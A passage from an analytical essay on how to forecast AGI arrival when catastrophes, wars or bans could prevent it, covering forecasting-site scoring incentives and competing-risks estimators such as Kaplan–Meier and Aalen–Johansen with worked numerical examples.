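This undermines the first reason for adding the condition. Experts who know nothing about nuclear war cannot work out either conditional probability, because both depend on how likely war is and when it would come. If Alice ignores war, she will answer 50 years, which is the net median. So experts' ignorance of other risks is a reason to ask for the net probability. Garrabrant in effect does this by proposing a resampling procedure that gives Alice a median of 50.

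The argument about plans holds up better. Suppose Alice runs a 30-year project to make AGI safe. In 51% of the futures where AGI ever arrives, it arrives before the project is finished, but the net probability would put her risk of being late at only 30%. The early dates are informative for her because most futures in which AGI would have taken 80 years end in war before her work is needed. This defence requires her to condition on AGI eventually arriving, however far in the future, which breaks Andersen and Keiding's rule against conditioning on the future. It also assumes that the project doesn't affect the risk of war.

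Another commenter on Garrabrant's post objects that the conditional forecast can get earlier as the possible setbacks get worse. The commenter's example is the first human to set foot on another planet, but the objection applies equally to AGI. Suppose AGI is 50 years away if all goes well, and there is a 40% chance of a setback. The average forecast is 54 years if the setback would delay AGI by ten years, 70 if the delay would be 50 years, and 130 if it would be 200 years. But if the setback is severe enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes those futures and the forecast drops back to 50 years. The commenter calls this an "absurd backward jump". With a more realistic range of setbacks, the change would be gradual, but the forecast would still eventually get earlier as the setbacks got worse.

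The jump makes sense for someone who is only preparing for AGI, since a permanent setback means there is nothing to prepare for. It makes much less sense in a forecast for general readers, who would see a date move 80 years closer because the outlook had worsened. It also gives a lot of weight to where the forecaster draws the line between a long delay and a permanent one. The actual chance of arrival avoids the problem. In this example, the chance of AGI within 60 years is 60% whether the setback costs 50 years, costs 200 or lasts for ever. (The net probability does have the jump, because it too leaves out a setback only once it counts as a preventing event.)

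### What happens when nobody is left to keep score

Forecasting sites reward accuracy with scores, but a catastrophe could leave nobody to calculate them. Forecasters therefore have a reason to report a probability conditional on no catastrophe coming first, even if the question doesn't ask for one.

Scoring rules normally encourage honesty. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating their real belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

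The property disappears if the scorer keeps only some of the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated observations. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the observations, the extremist's average error is about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). On the highest 5% of observations alone, the extremist's average error is smaller (1.16 against 1.35). The paper also presents a general result. If only certain outcomes count, the best-scoring forecast is the probability distribution conditional on those outcomes, which is the true distribution restricted to them and rescaled to total 100%.

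Applied to AGI, suppose a yes-or-no question asks whether it will arrive by time t, and extinction before AGI leaves nobody to score the answer. A forecaster who states probability p has an expected Brier score of

F₁(1 − p)² + S p²,

with no term for the futures in which a preventing event came first. The lowest value is at p = F₁/(F₁ + S), which is the same as F₁/(1 − F₂), the not-yet-prevented probability. With hazards of 1% and 0.2%, the best-scoring answer for year 100 is 65.9%, although the forecaster believes that the actual chance is 58.2%. The reward for this is small, since the expected score improves only from 0.204 to 0.199.

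Extinction caused by AGI works in the opposite direction. If AGI kills everyone before the question pays out, the unscored future is one in which the correct answer was "yes". Let q be the chance of this when AGI arrives. The best-scoring answer becomes

(1 − q)F₁ / ((1 − q)F₁ + S).

In the same example, a q of 2% lowers the best-scoring answer only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.5%. At a q of about 28%, the two distortions cancel out and the honest answer again scores best. At 50%, the best-scoring answer is 49%, well below the actual chance. A forecaster therefore has a reason to understate the chance of AGI if they expect it to be quickly fatal, and to overstate it if they worry mainly about nuclear war.

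### Metaculus's AGI questions

The main AGI question on Metaculus requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, answer questions in many fields of expertise and solve interview-level programming problems. In the wording that the prediction market site Manifold copied, the question resolves on a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. All three require the system to exist, so none covers a world in which humanity has died out or can no longer build AGI.

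Metaculus has since changed the text. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* still includes the four abilities, but its expertise test now requires only a 90% average, while the older wording also required at least 75% in every subject. The change makes the milestone slightly easier to reach and doesn't concern extinction.

The question asks for a date and stays open until the end of 2199. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks Metaculus users about an easier milestone and closes on 1 January 2200. With dates this distant, a forecaster gets a score if AGI arrives or if people survive to close the question, but not if extinction comes first. The best-scoring curve is therefore F₁(t) divided by 1 − F₂(2199), which lies between the two conditional probabilities. With hazards of 1% and 0.2%, its median is 60 years away, close to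 the never-prevented median of 58 and well short of the actual median of 76.

The distortion should be far smaller for the forecasts that Metaculus users actually make, because they expect AGI soon. In November 2025 they put the probability of human extinction before 2100 at 1% (jzima, 2017, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*). Even if all of that 1% came before AGI, conditioning would raise a 50% chance of AGI to only 50.5%. If the probability of extinction were 5%, the chance of AGI would rise to 52.6%. By comparison, the median on Metaculus's main AGI question moved by more than two years, from September 2032 in March 2026 to April 2030 in December.

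The 1% is not entirely trustworthy, though, because the same incentive applies to it more strongly. If forecasters won't be scored in the event of extinction, their best-scoring answer to a question about extinction is zero. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which had a forecast of 2% in October 2025, has the same flaw. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), which asks when the last human will die, can never be scored, because either the condition is met and nobody is left to award points, or it isn't and there is no date to score.

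This incentive may not change what people forecast. A contributor to the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* finds it unpersuasive, because it is virtually certain that by 2100 the user will be dead, Metaculus will be gone or its points will no longer matter to the user. This objection is fair for questions that run for a century. It is weaker for AGI by 2030, because users can expect to see their scores, but there is also little time for a catastrophe to come first.

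The AGI question resolves on the date when somebody publicly describes the system, for example in a press release or a paper, which may be later than the date AGI arrives. If a company built AGI in secret and it killed everyone before the announcement, the question would never resolve. If the deaths came three years after the announcement, forecasters would already have their scores. So for this question, q is the chance of a catastrophe before or very soon after the announcement, and the 2% for extinction within five years mostly covers slower catastrophes.

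Changing the resolution text cannot fully solve the problem. A rule that extinction counts as "AGI never arrived" would clarify the question, but nobody would be alive to apply it. The usual statistical remedy fails for the same reason. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by stated probability, rather than by what happened, and comparing each group with its average outcome, but this works only if the evaluator can see all the outcomes.

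Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend another design, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Forecasters can be scored without waiting for the outcome, so extinction no longer removes the futures in which a pessimist was right. But a forecaster who knows something the others don't may score better by leaving it out of their forecast.

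Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* relies instead on a retrospective estimate. In 2100, a panel of experts is to estimate how likely humanity was to survive from 2024 until then, and traders bet on a number that describes that estimate. The market can resolve only if humanity has survived, but a trader who thought the century was dangerous can still win if the panel agrees. Because the panel members will all be survivors, they may underestimate the danger.

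## The case for forecasting AGI as if nothing could stop it

Some forecasters want to know when AGI would arrive if nothing could prevent it. For that purpose, it is reasonable to treat extinction as censoring, although doing so overestimates the chance that AGI will actually arrive.

In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018), Young, Stensrud and colleagues explain the difference using a trial of estrogen therapy for prostate cancer, in which some of the men die of heart disease first. They define two risks of dying from the cancer if every man took the treatment. The risk "without elimination of competing events" is the share who would die of it if other diseases took their usual course. The risk "under elimination of competing events" is the share who would die of it if no one could die of anything else. For AGI, the risk without elimination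 corresponds to the actual chance of arrival, and the risk under elimination corresponds to the net probability.

Whether a death from heart disease counts as censoring depends on which risk the analyst wants to estimate. A man who dies of heart disease will certainly never die of prostate cancer, so his outcome in the actual world is known. But nobody knows what would have happened to him if heart disease did not exist, and censoring is the standard way to treat an unknown outcome. Similarly, if humanity died out in 2050, it would be unknown whether AGI would otherwise have arrived in, say, 2060.

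### A question about technology

The net probability changes only when the outlook for AI research changes, which is one reason to prefer it. A treaty that makes extinction less likely raises the actual chance of AGI, but it doesn't change the net probability because it doesn't speed up research.

Young and colleagues make a similar distinction between two effects of a medical treatment. A drug that caused fatal heart attacks would reduce deaths from prostate cancer, because some men would die of heart attacks before the cancer could kill them. This reduction is part of the drug's "total effect" on cancer deaths, but not of its "direct effect", which compares the risk of cancer death with and without the drug if all other deaths were eliminated. Someone who wants to know whether a new algorithm has brought AGI closer is asking about a direct effect.

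The net probability also makes forecasts easier to compare. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project each put their own estimates into a shared model, so when their dates differ, they can trace the difference to an input, such as how quickly AI is speeding up programmers. If each of them had also privately allowed for war and regulation, two people with identical views on the technology could have published different dates, and readers could not have told whether they disagreed about technology or politics. Garrabrant also prefers to set other catastrophes aside because this helps people find where they disagree.

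Planners have a further reason to want a forecast that assumes no intervention, because they may be the ones who decide whether to intervene. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they agree to a pause, and forecasters think a pause is as likely as not. The overall chance is then 50%, which includes a guess about what officials will decide. An official who takes 50% as the chance if governments do nothing will underestimate it by 30 percentage points.

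In August 2026, the AI Futures Project chose this kind of forecast, which assumes that AI goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters admitted that they "hadn't thought much about this" before, and they have since edited the supplementary materials that implied otherwise.

By November, Lifland and colleagues had changed the wording of their assumption to "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which rules out less. A war that wrecked chip factories would violate the August assumption, but it would violate the November one only if the war's purpose was to slow AI. The newer wording also fits the group's model better. Companies and governments could technically spend far more on AI than anyone plans to, but the model's inputs follow trends in computing power and labour rather than the fastest possible pace.

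The November update also shows why such a forecast is useful to people who want to change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause, ideally across the industry, followed by an international agreement. If their forecast included the chance of a pause, growing support for one would move their dates later and make the case for it seem weaker.

However, such a forecast may become impossible to score. If governments halt AI development in 2027, nobody will find out whether AI would have replaced human researchers that year. People could also disagree about whether a milder slowdown, such as a few months of mandatory safety tests, was "substantial". The AI Futures Project partly makes up for this by checking the pace of progress before any milestone is reached. In August it estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

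### "Without major negative disruption"

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, relies on a similar assumption but leaves its meaning more open. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 edition, which asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest edition, from 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the questions barely change from year to year, apart from small edits to task descriptions and some additions, so the 2024 edition very probably kept the assumption.

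A respondent could follow this instruction in two ways. They could think through the possible futures, discard those in which a disaster disrupts science, and report how often the machines arrive in the rest. That gives a conditional probability, which is tilted towards early dates. Or they could imagine research going on much as it does now, without considering disasters, which gives a net probability. One commenter on *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* strongly suspects that most people who answer such questions already do something close to the second, and would be surprised if rewording the questions changed survey results much. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which would be a good way to find out which approach respondents take.

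However, the instruction does not quite match either definition. It rules out long delays as well as events that prevent AGI for ever, since a ten-year war is also a major negative disruption. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might not count as such a disruption, since the rest of science would carry on. And because the instruction rules out only negative disruptions, a respondent can still allow for positive ones, such as a sudden boom in research funding.

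The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers also fits a net or conditional reading. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, to which the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. Every such curve eventually reaches 100%, so even someone who thought AGI had a 10% chance of never arriving would get a curve on which its arrival was certain.

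The survey contains a rough test of how much the assumption matters. Other respondents, who were not told to assume anything about disruption, predicted when machines would be able to do every human *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, about 70 years later than the forecast made under the assumption, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues mention the missing instruction as one possible reason for the gap.

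Preventing events can hardly be the main reason the answers about tasks and occupations differ. If the hazard of AGI is constant, a net median of 24 years, as in the answers about tasks, means a hazard of 2.9% a year. For preventing events to push the actual median out to 93 years, as in the answers about occupations, their hazard would also have to be about 2.9% a year, which would leave AGI only an even chance of ever arriving. Few researchers can have been that pessimistic in 2023. Smaller changes in the question format also had large effects. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave a median of 17 years for the task milestone, while those who named a probability for each year gave 34. The choice between a net and a conditional reading matters much less. With a preventing hazard of 0.2% a year, a net median of 24 years corresponds to a median of about 22 years among futures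 in which nothing ever prevents AGI.

### Drawing another future

A forecaster can use Garrabrant's procedure to get a net probability from a set of imagined or simulated futures, some of which end in catastrophe. The forecaster draws a future at random. If it reaches AGI, the forecaster records the date. If it ends in a catastrophe at time t, the forecaster draws a replacement from the futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened before t. If the replacement also ends in a catastrophe, the forecaster replaces it by the same rule, using the later time, and continues until a future reaches AGI. Repeating the procedure many times gives a distribution of AGI dates.

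The five simulated futures from earlier show how this works. AGI arrives in three of them, in 2040, 2060 and 2080, and humanity dies out in the other two, in 2050 and 2070. Suppose the first draw is the 2050 extinction. Three futures have had neither AGI nor extinction by then, and the replacement is equally likely to be any of them. If the replacement is the 2070 extinction, the only future left to draw is the one with AGI in 2080.

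The procedure can therefore arrive at 2060 in two ways. It can draw the 2060 future first, with a probability of 1/5, or it can draw the 2050 extinction and then replace it with the 2060 future, with a probability of 1/5 × 1/3. The total probability is 26.7%. The 2040 future has a 20% chance because it can only come up on the first draw, and 2080 gets the remaining 53.3%.

| AGI by | Futures that have reached AGI | Garrabrant's procedure | Conditioning on AGI arriving |
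|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 20% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 2060 | 40% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| 2080 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Garrabrant's procedure gives exactly the same numbers as the naive curve. Kaplan–Meier splits a censored case's share equally among the cases still under observation, and drawing a replacement at random from the intact futures splits it the same way.

In ordinary conditioning on AGI arriving, the forecaster also discards the 2050 extinction and draws again. The only difference is that the new draw is from all five futures, so it may be the one with AGI in 2040, even though the discarded future had already reached 2050 without AGI. Conditioning therefore moves probability towards early dates.

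The match with the naive curve holds for any number of futures. At every moment u, the forecaster's current future is a random draw from those still intact, so the probability that AGI arrives in the next short interval du is λ₁(u) du. If a catastrophe strikes, the forecaster switches to another intact future and keeps waiting for AGI. The probability of waiting beyond t is therefore exp(−Λ₁(t)), so the probability that AGI arrives by t is 1 − exp(−Λ₁(t)), which is the naive curve.

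Another commenter on Garrabrant's post suggests keeping only the futures that reach AGI and weighting them differently. This works if each future's weight is one divided by the probability that no war would have come by its AGI date. Alice, who expects a nuclear war within the century, gives the world only a 20% chance of avoiding war until year 80, so an AGI date in that year gets a weight of 5. A date in year 20 gets a weight of 1.25. The weights make up for the late AGI dates that war mostly cut off, so those dates count in full again. Young and colleagues weight patients in the same way, but a patient's weight can also depend on what the doctors have recorded about that patient so far.

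### When an arms race hastens both AGI and war

That addition matters because the naive curve gives the net probability when the AGI date and the catastrophe date are independent, but generally not otherwise. There are good reasons to doubt that they are independent. A commenter on *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* points to ENIAC, an early computer that the US military used for artillery tables and nuclear weapon simulations, and expects military conflict to both raise the risk of nuclear war and hasten AGI.

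Suppose that half of all futures contain an arms race. In those, the hazard of AGI is 4% a year and the hazard of a war that ends humanity is 2%. In the calm half, the hazards are 1% and 0.2%. Within each half, the dates of AGI and war are independent, so the net probability of AGI depends only on the AGI hazard. If war were impossible, AGI would arrive within 50 years in 1 − exp(−2) = 86.5% of the arms-race futures and 1 − exp(−0.5) = 39.3% of the calm ones. The net probability across all futures is the average, 62.9%.

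If the forecaster pools all the futures and censors the wars, the naive curve reaches only 58.5% by year 50. War mostly removes arms-race futures, where AGI was close. By year 50, only 8% of the intact futures contain an arms race, compared with 18% if war had removed none. The average AGI hazard among the intact futures is therefore 1.25% a year instead of 1.55%.

The same error appears in Garrabrant's procedure. When an arms-race future ends in war in year 30, about four in five of the futures that could replace it are calm, so the forecaster usually replaces a future where AGI was near with one where it is far away.

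Some shared causes have the opposite effect. Political stability might bring AGI sooner, because research needs steady funding, and might also make a fatal war less likely. In the table, half of all futures are stable, with hazards of 4% for AGI and 0.2% for war. The other half are unstable, with hazards of 1% for AGI and 2% for war.

| Shared cause | Net probability by year 50 | Naive curve | Actual chance |
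|---|---|---|---|
| An arms race hastens AGI and war | 62.9% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Stability hastens AGI and makes war less likely | 62.9% | 68.0% | 54.7% |

The naive curve underestimates the net probability of AGI when AGI and catastrophe tend to come early in the same futures, and overestimates it when catastrophe tends to strike futures where AGI is far off. Bans probably lead to an underestimate, as an arms race does, because governments are most likely to ban AI when it is advancing fast enough to frighten them.

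A forecaster who knows which futures contain an arms race can correct the error by always replacing one arms-race future with another, which gives 62.9%. Young and colleagues require the equivalent for patients. Once the analyst has accounted for everything measured about a man with prostate cancer, his death from something else must carry no further information about when the cancer would have killed him. They call such assumptions "untestable", and a single unmeasured cause of both kinds of death is enough to violate them. Estimating the actual chance does not require this assumption, since the forecaster only has to count the futures in which AGI came first.

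A result Tsiatis proved in 1975 implies that observing what happens, even on thousands of Earths, would not settle whether the dates are independent. But people who build their own simulations know how the two events depend on each other, because they wrote the rules. They can set the war hazard to zero and run the simulation again, which would give 62.9% in the example without any replacement draws. A commenter on Garrabrant's post comes close to recommending this by proposing to ask Alice what she would predict about AGI if her model contained no other considerations.

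### What would have to make war impossible

A forecaster can set the war hazard to zero with a line of code, but in the real world something would have to prevent war, and it could also affect AI research. In the arms race example, a lasting peace agreement that ruled out war would presumably end the arms race too. All futures would then be calm, and the probability of AGI within 50 years would be 39.3%. If war became impossible but the arms race somehow continued, the probability would be 62.9%. Both are answers to "How likely is AGI if there can be no war?", and the difference between them is more than five times the error from ignoring the dependence.

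Young and colleagues raise the same problem in medicine. Their method needs a well-defined intervention, and they consider this requirement "particularly problematic" when the analysis supposes that something unspecified has eliminated all other causes of death. One can at least imagine a drug that eliminates heart disease, but it is much harder to think of anything that would prevent every war without changing military spending on AI, trade in chips or the movement of researchers.

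A world without bans is easier to describe, though some versions of it would change AI research a great deal. Governments might be too weak to enforce a ban, in which case they might also be too weak to protect the supply of chips and power. AI might never alarm anyone, perhaps because it stayed less capable. Or governments might be able to ban it and choose not to. Research goes on roughly as it would have anyway only in the last case, which is close to what Lifland and colleagues now assume. Governments could adopt "no substantial deliberate slowdown" as a policy, but no policy of theirs could make nuclear war impossible.

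A forecaster can therefore remove some preventing events and leave others in, as the framework of Young and colleagues allows. Suppose the yearly hazards are 1% for AGI, 0.2% for extinction and 1% for a permanent worldwide ban, independent of each other. The actual chance of AGI within 100 years is 40.4%. It would be 58.2% if a ban were impossible, and 63.2% if extinction were impossible too. Legislators deciding whether to pass the ban need the 58.2% figure, because they control whether there is a ban but would still face the risk of extinction without one.

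## Estimating arrival probabilities with the Aalen–Johansen method

The earlier examples put known hazards directly into a formula. Someone who runs a simulation usually has only a list of what happened in each run and when, and some runs may have stopped before anything happened. The Aalen–Johansen estimator uses this list to estimate the actual chance of arrival.

It goes through the runs in order of time. Each time AGI arrives in one of them, it adds

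(share of runs with neither event just before) × (arrivals at that moment ÷ runs still at risk).

A run is at risk until AGI arrives, a preventing event happens, or follow-up ends. The first factor comes from an ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation that treats both AGI arrival and preventing events as events. The second is an estimate of the AGI hazard at that moment. Their product estimates the term λ₁(u)S(u) du in the integral for the cumulative incidence function.

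### Ten simulated futures

In a hypothetical set of ten simulation runs, AGI arrives in four, in years 3, 6, 10 and 15. Two others end in permanent collapse, in years 5 and 12. One crashes in year 8 before either event occurs, and the remaining three reach the end of the simulation in year 20 without either event.

| Year | What happens | Runs at risk | Neither event just before | AGI so far | Collapse so far | Naive curve for AGI |
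|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | AGI arrives | 10 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | Collapse | 9 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | AGI arrives | 8 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 21.3% |
| 8 | One run is cut off | 7 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 21.3% |
| 10 | AGI arrives | 6 | 70% | 31.7% | 10% | 34.4% |
| 12 | Collapse | 5 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| 15 | AGI arrives | 4 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 21.7% | 50.8% |
| 20 | Three runs are cut off | 3 | 35% | 43.3% | 21.7% | 50.8% |

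Going into year 10, for example, the estimated chance that neither AGI nor collapse has occurred is 70%. One of the six runs still at risk reaches AGI that year, so the estimated chance of AGI rises by 70% × 1/6, or 11.7 percentage points. Each collapse raises the estimated chance of collapse by the same rule. By year 20, the chance of AGI is 43.3%, the chance of collapse is 21.7%, and the chance that neither has occurred is 35%.

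The naive curve, calculated by treating the two collapses like the crash in year 8, reaches 50.8%. A forecaster who used it would report a median arrival date of year 15. On the correct curve, the chance of AGI is still below half at year 20, so there is no median by then.

The 50.8% figure is too high whatever would have happened in the crashed run. If that run had reached AGI by year 20, five of the ten futures (50%) would have AGI by then; otherwise, four (40%) would.

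*Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator* (Mao, 2026) describes an equivalent calculation that is easy to check by hand. The calculation counts only the runs whose state in year 20 is known, and gives extra weight to runs that could have been cut off but weren't. Six of the seven runs under observation in year 8 were not cut off, so each of those six counts as 7/6 of a run. The AGI arrivals in years 3 and 6 count once each and those in years 10 and 15 count 7/6 each, for a total of 4.33 out of ten.

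The differences are just as large in real data. Putter and colleagues followed 329 men in Amsterdam with HIV until they developed AIDS or a more dangerous variant of the virus appeared, whichever came first. The first AIDS diagnosis came after 1.44 years, with 309 men at risk and an estimated 97.23% still free of both events, so it added 0.9723 × 1/309, or about 0.3 percentage points, to the estimated probability of AIDS first. After 13 years, the Aalen–Johansen estimates were 40.8% for AIDS first and 37.5% for the variant first. The naive estimates were 56.7% and 49.6%, which add up to 106%.

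Free software does the arithmetic, but users need to check how events are coded. The Python library scikit-survival uses 0 for a run that was cut off and a different positive number for each kind of event. Its guide, *Analysis of Competing Risks*, uses data on 35 leukaemia patients, some of whom relapsed and some of whom died from their transplant. The guide plots a naive curve for relapse by counting code 1 as the event, although its labels assign code 1 to transplant deaths. It also describes the cumulative incidence of relapse as a probability "given that the patient has not died from other causes". That would be a conditional probability, which is higher. Running the ten futures through the software first is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

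### When counting is enough

If no run is cut off early, the estimator reduces to counting runs. Just before any event, the share of the N runs with no event yet is n/N, where n is the number at risk. Each arrival therefore adds n/N × 1/n = 1/N to the estimated probability of arrival. If the crashed run had continued to year 20 without either event, the estimates would have been 4/10 for AGI, 2/10 for collapse and 4/10 for neither.

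Many forecasters who simulate futures will never need the Aalen–Johansen estimator, because they can let every run continue to the same date and count the outcomes. They need it when some runs stop early, perhaps because of a crash or a limited computing budget. The reason for stopping then matters. If the run in year 8 crashed because its AI sector was growing faster than the software could handle, AGI was probably close, and 43.3% is too low. A modeller who suspects this can report a range of 40% to 50%, which covers every possible outcome of the unfinished run. This range is narrow enough to be useful with one crash in ten runs, but it would be almost worthless with five.

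### There is only one Earth

An obvious objection is that the method needs many cases, such as the 329 men in a medical study, but we have observed only one civilisation trying to build AGI.

The ten futures are output from a model, so 43.3% is an estimate of what the model implies. With ten runs, chance alone could easily shift it by 15 points or more. With 10,000 runs the typical error would be about half a point, but the forecast could still be poor if the modeller had guessed the war hazard wrongly.

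A forecaster without a simulation doesn't need the estimator either, because there is no sample to estimate from and no run that could be cut off. Anyone who can state hazards for AGI and for preventing events, even as rough guesses, can put both into the integral and get F₁.

The objection is weaker when the cases are earlier attempts to build ambitious technologies. Some succeeded, researchers abandoned others, and the rest are still under way. Abandonment would be the competing event, and the ongoing projects would be censored. The estimator would give the share of such projects that succeed within 20, 50 or 100 years.

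Nobody appears to have published such a study for technologies close to AGI in scale. The nearest example, *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022), records how long each drug spends at a stage of development and how the stage ends. The drug can advance, the company can discontinue it, or it can drop out of the records without a stated outcome, often because the company stops reporting on it. The study treats dropping out of the records as a separate competing risk, because counting these drugs as failures would exaggerate how many drugs fail and censoring them would discard information.

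The estimated chance of success, however, is the same whether silence counts as a separate outcome or as a kind of failure, because in both cases the drug is treated as no longer able to succeed. Censoring the silent drugs would change the estimate, because it assumes that they go on to succeed at the same rate as the rest. AI companies also stop talking about projects, so an analyst of AI projects would also have to choose whether to censor the silent ones.

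Crowdfunding research has instead treated failures as censored. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) reports that fewer than half of projects reach their funding goal, and describes a method that uses censored regression to account for the failures and predict how long a project would take to become "potentially successful". This prediction is reasonable for a campaign that could have stayed open longer, but it does not estimate the share of projects that get funded.

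### A list of successes

The closest attempt to build a reference class for AGI leaves out the failures. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, places AGI among ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. It lists achievements that took 78 years on average, such as the step from the first powered flight to the Moon landing and the spread of the steam engine.

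The supplement acknowledges that its list contains only successes, and that it would ideally have included data on how often such fields succeed. Such a list can show how long success takes when it comes, which is the never-prevented distribution, with its tilt towards early dates, but not how often success comes. To correct for this bias, the supplement divides its conservative estimate by three. Together with other adjustments, this gives a 1 in 300 chance that the first year of trying succeeds, and a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort. With a record of abandoned projects, forecasters could estimate the factor of three instead of guessing it.

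The 25% also depends on what counts as a year. The framework counts years of sustained research, so the count stops if researchers give up. Its figure is therefore closer to a net probability than to the actual chance that AGI arrives within a century. If researchers abandoned the field for good at a rate of 1% a year, the same assumptions would give about 17% by the hundredth calendar year. (The framework deliberately ignores how close existing AI is to AGI, so neither number is a sensible forecast for 2026.)

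Kaplan–Meier suits some reference classes. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied it to well-known conjectures on Wikipedia and found that the unresolved share halves about every 117 years. Censoring open conjectures is reasonable because they can still be resolved later, and there is no obvious competing event. Selection is again a problem, since old conjectures may be easier to remember if somebody solved them, and unusually hard ones may be more famous. The data also end in 2020, before AI began to settle famous open problems, so the half-life is probably much shorter now.

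Abandonment is not always final. Several countries have shelved nuclear power programmes and later returned to them. An analyst who codes the shelving as the end of the attempt will miss any later success, and the same problem arises with collapses and pauses.

### Several states in one matrix

The general form of the estimator handles reversible events. It describes each future by its current state, such as "waiting", "AGI" or "collapsed", and tracks moves between states.

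When some cases drop out of observation, we can't estimate the chance of getting from one state to another just by counting how many cases in the first state end up in the second. Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, divided time into slices so thin that each contains at most one move. For each slice, they calculated the fraction of cases that moved from one state to another, using only the cases under observation in it, and then multiplied the results across slices.

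Each slice has a matrix, with one row for every state a future can be in beforehand and one column for every state it can be in afterwards. In the example with ten futures, the matrix for year 10 is:

| | To waiting | To AGI | To collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From waiting | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| From AGI | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From collapsed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One of six waiting futures reaches AGI, and futures in the other two states stay where they are. In the notation of Gorfine, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes*, which they wrote for the STRATOS Initiative, a collaboration that produces statistical guidance, the estimate is

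P̂(0, t) = ∏ (I + dΛ̂(u)), multiplied over all times u up to t.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every future in its present state. In the matrix dΛ̂(u), the entry for a move from state k to state l is the number of such moves at time u divided by the number of futures observed in state k just before u. Each diagonal entry is minus the fraction of futures that leave that state. If every future starts in the waiting state, the top row of the product gives the probability of each state at time t. For the ten futures, these probabilities are 35%, 43.3% and 21.7%, as before. If "dead" is the only other state, the formula reduces to Kaplan–Meier.

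If AGI could kill everyone, the model needs separate states for extinction before and after AGI arrives. Gorfine and colleagues similarly separate deaths with and without recurrence in a trial of 929 patients with colon cancer, 452 of whom died, 414 of them after a recurrence. The chance of ever having had a recurrence is then the chance of being alive after one plus the chance of having died after one. Likewise, the chance that AGI has arrived is the chance that it has arrived and humanity is still alive, plus the chance that humanity went extinct after it arrived. With a single extinction state, the apparent chance of arrival would fall whenever AGI proved fatal, because those futures would no longer be counted as arrivals.

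Aalen and Johansen derived the method for Markov processes, in which what happens next depends on the current state and the date but not on how the case reached that state. A civilisation that has already collapsed once may well violate this assumption. Gorfine and colleagues report that the estimated probability of being in each state is still valid, provided that censoring is independent of how the cases develop.

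Mao's explanation is that the estimator exactly equals a weighted count, like the one that gave 4.33 out of ten, plus a correction based on a memoryless prediction of what the cut-off cases would have done. The correction averages out to zero in large samples even when the prediction is wrong. In Mao's simulations, omitting it increased the variance by up to 34%.

The protection doesn't extend to forecasts that start from a later state. If a collapsed world's chance of reaching AGI depends on its past, the matrix product from year 30 onwards can give the wrong chance for a world that is collapsed in year 30, however many runs there are. It is safer to select the runs that are collapsed in year 30 and analyse them afresh from that year. Gorfine and colleagues mention this technique, called landmarking.

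### A collapse that ends in recovery

Both collapses in the ten futures were permanent. Suppose instead that the world that collapsed in year 5 recovers in year 9 and reaches AGI in year 18. Its 10% of the probability moves to "collapsed" in year 5 and back to "waiting" in year 9. This raises the waiting share from 70% to 80% and the number of runs at risk from six to seven, so each later event adds 80%/7, or 11.4 percentage points.

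| State in year 20 | First collapse coded as final | First collapse coded as recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has arrived | 43.3% | 54.3% |
| Collapsed | 21.7% | 11.4% |
| Still waiting | 35.0% | 34.3% |

The first column simply never sees the arrival in year 18, because the analyst stopped following that run in year 5.

A short formula gives the long-run effect. Let a be the chance that AGI comes before the next collapse, and let r be the share of collapses from which the world returns to its starting state. AGI can arrive eventually in two ways. It can come before the next collapse, with probability a, or the world can collapse, recover and face the same prospects again. If E is the chance that AGI ever arrives, then

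E = a + (1 − a)rE, so E = a/(1 − (1 − a)r).

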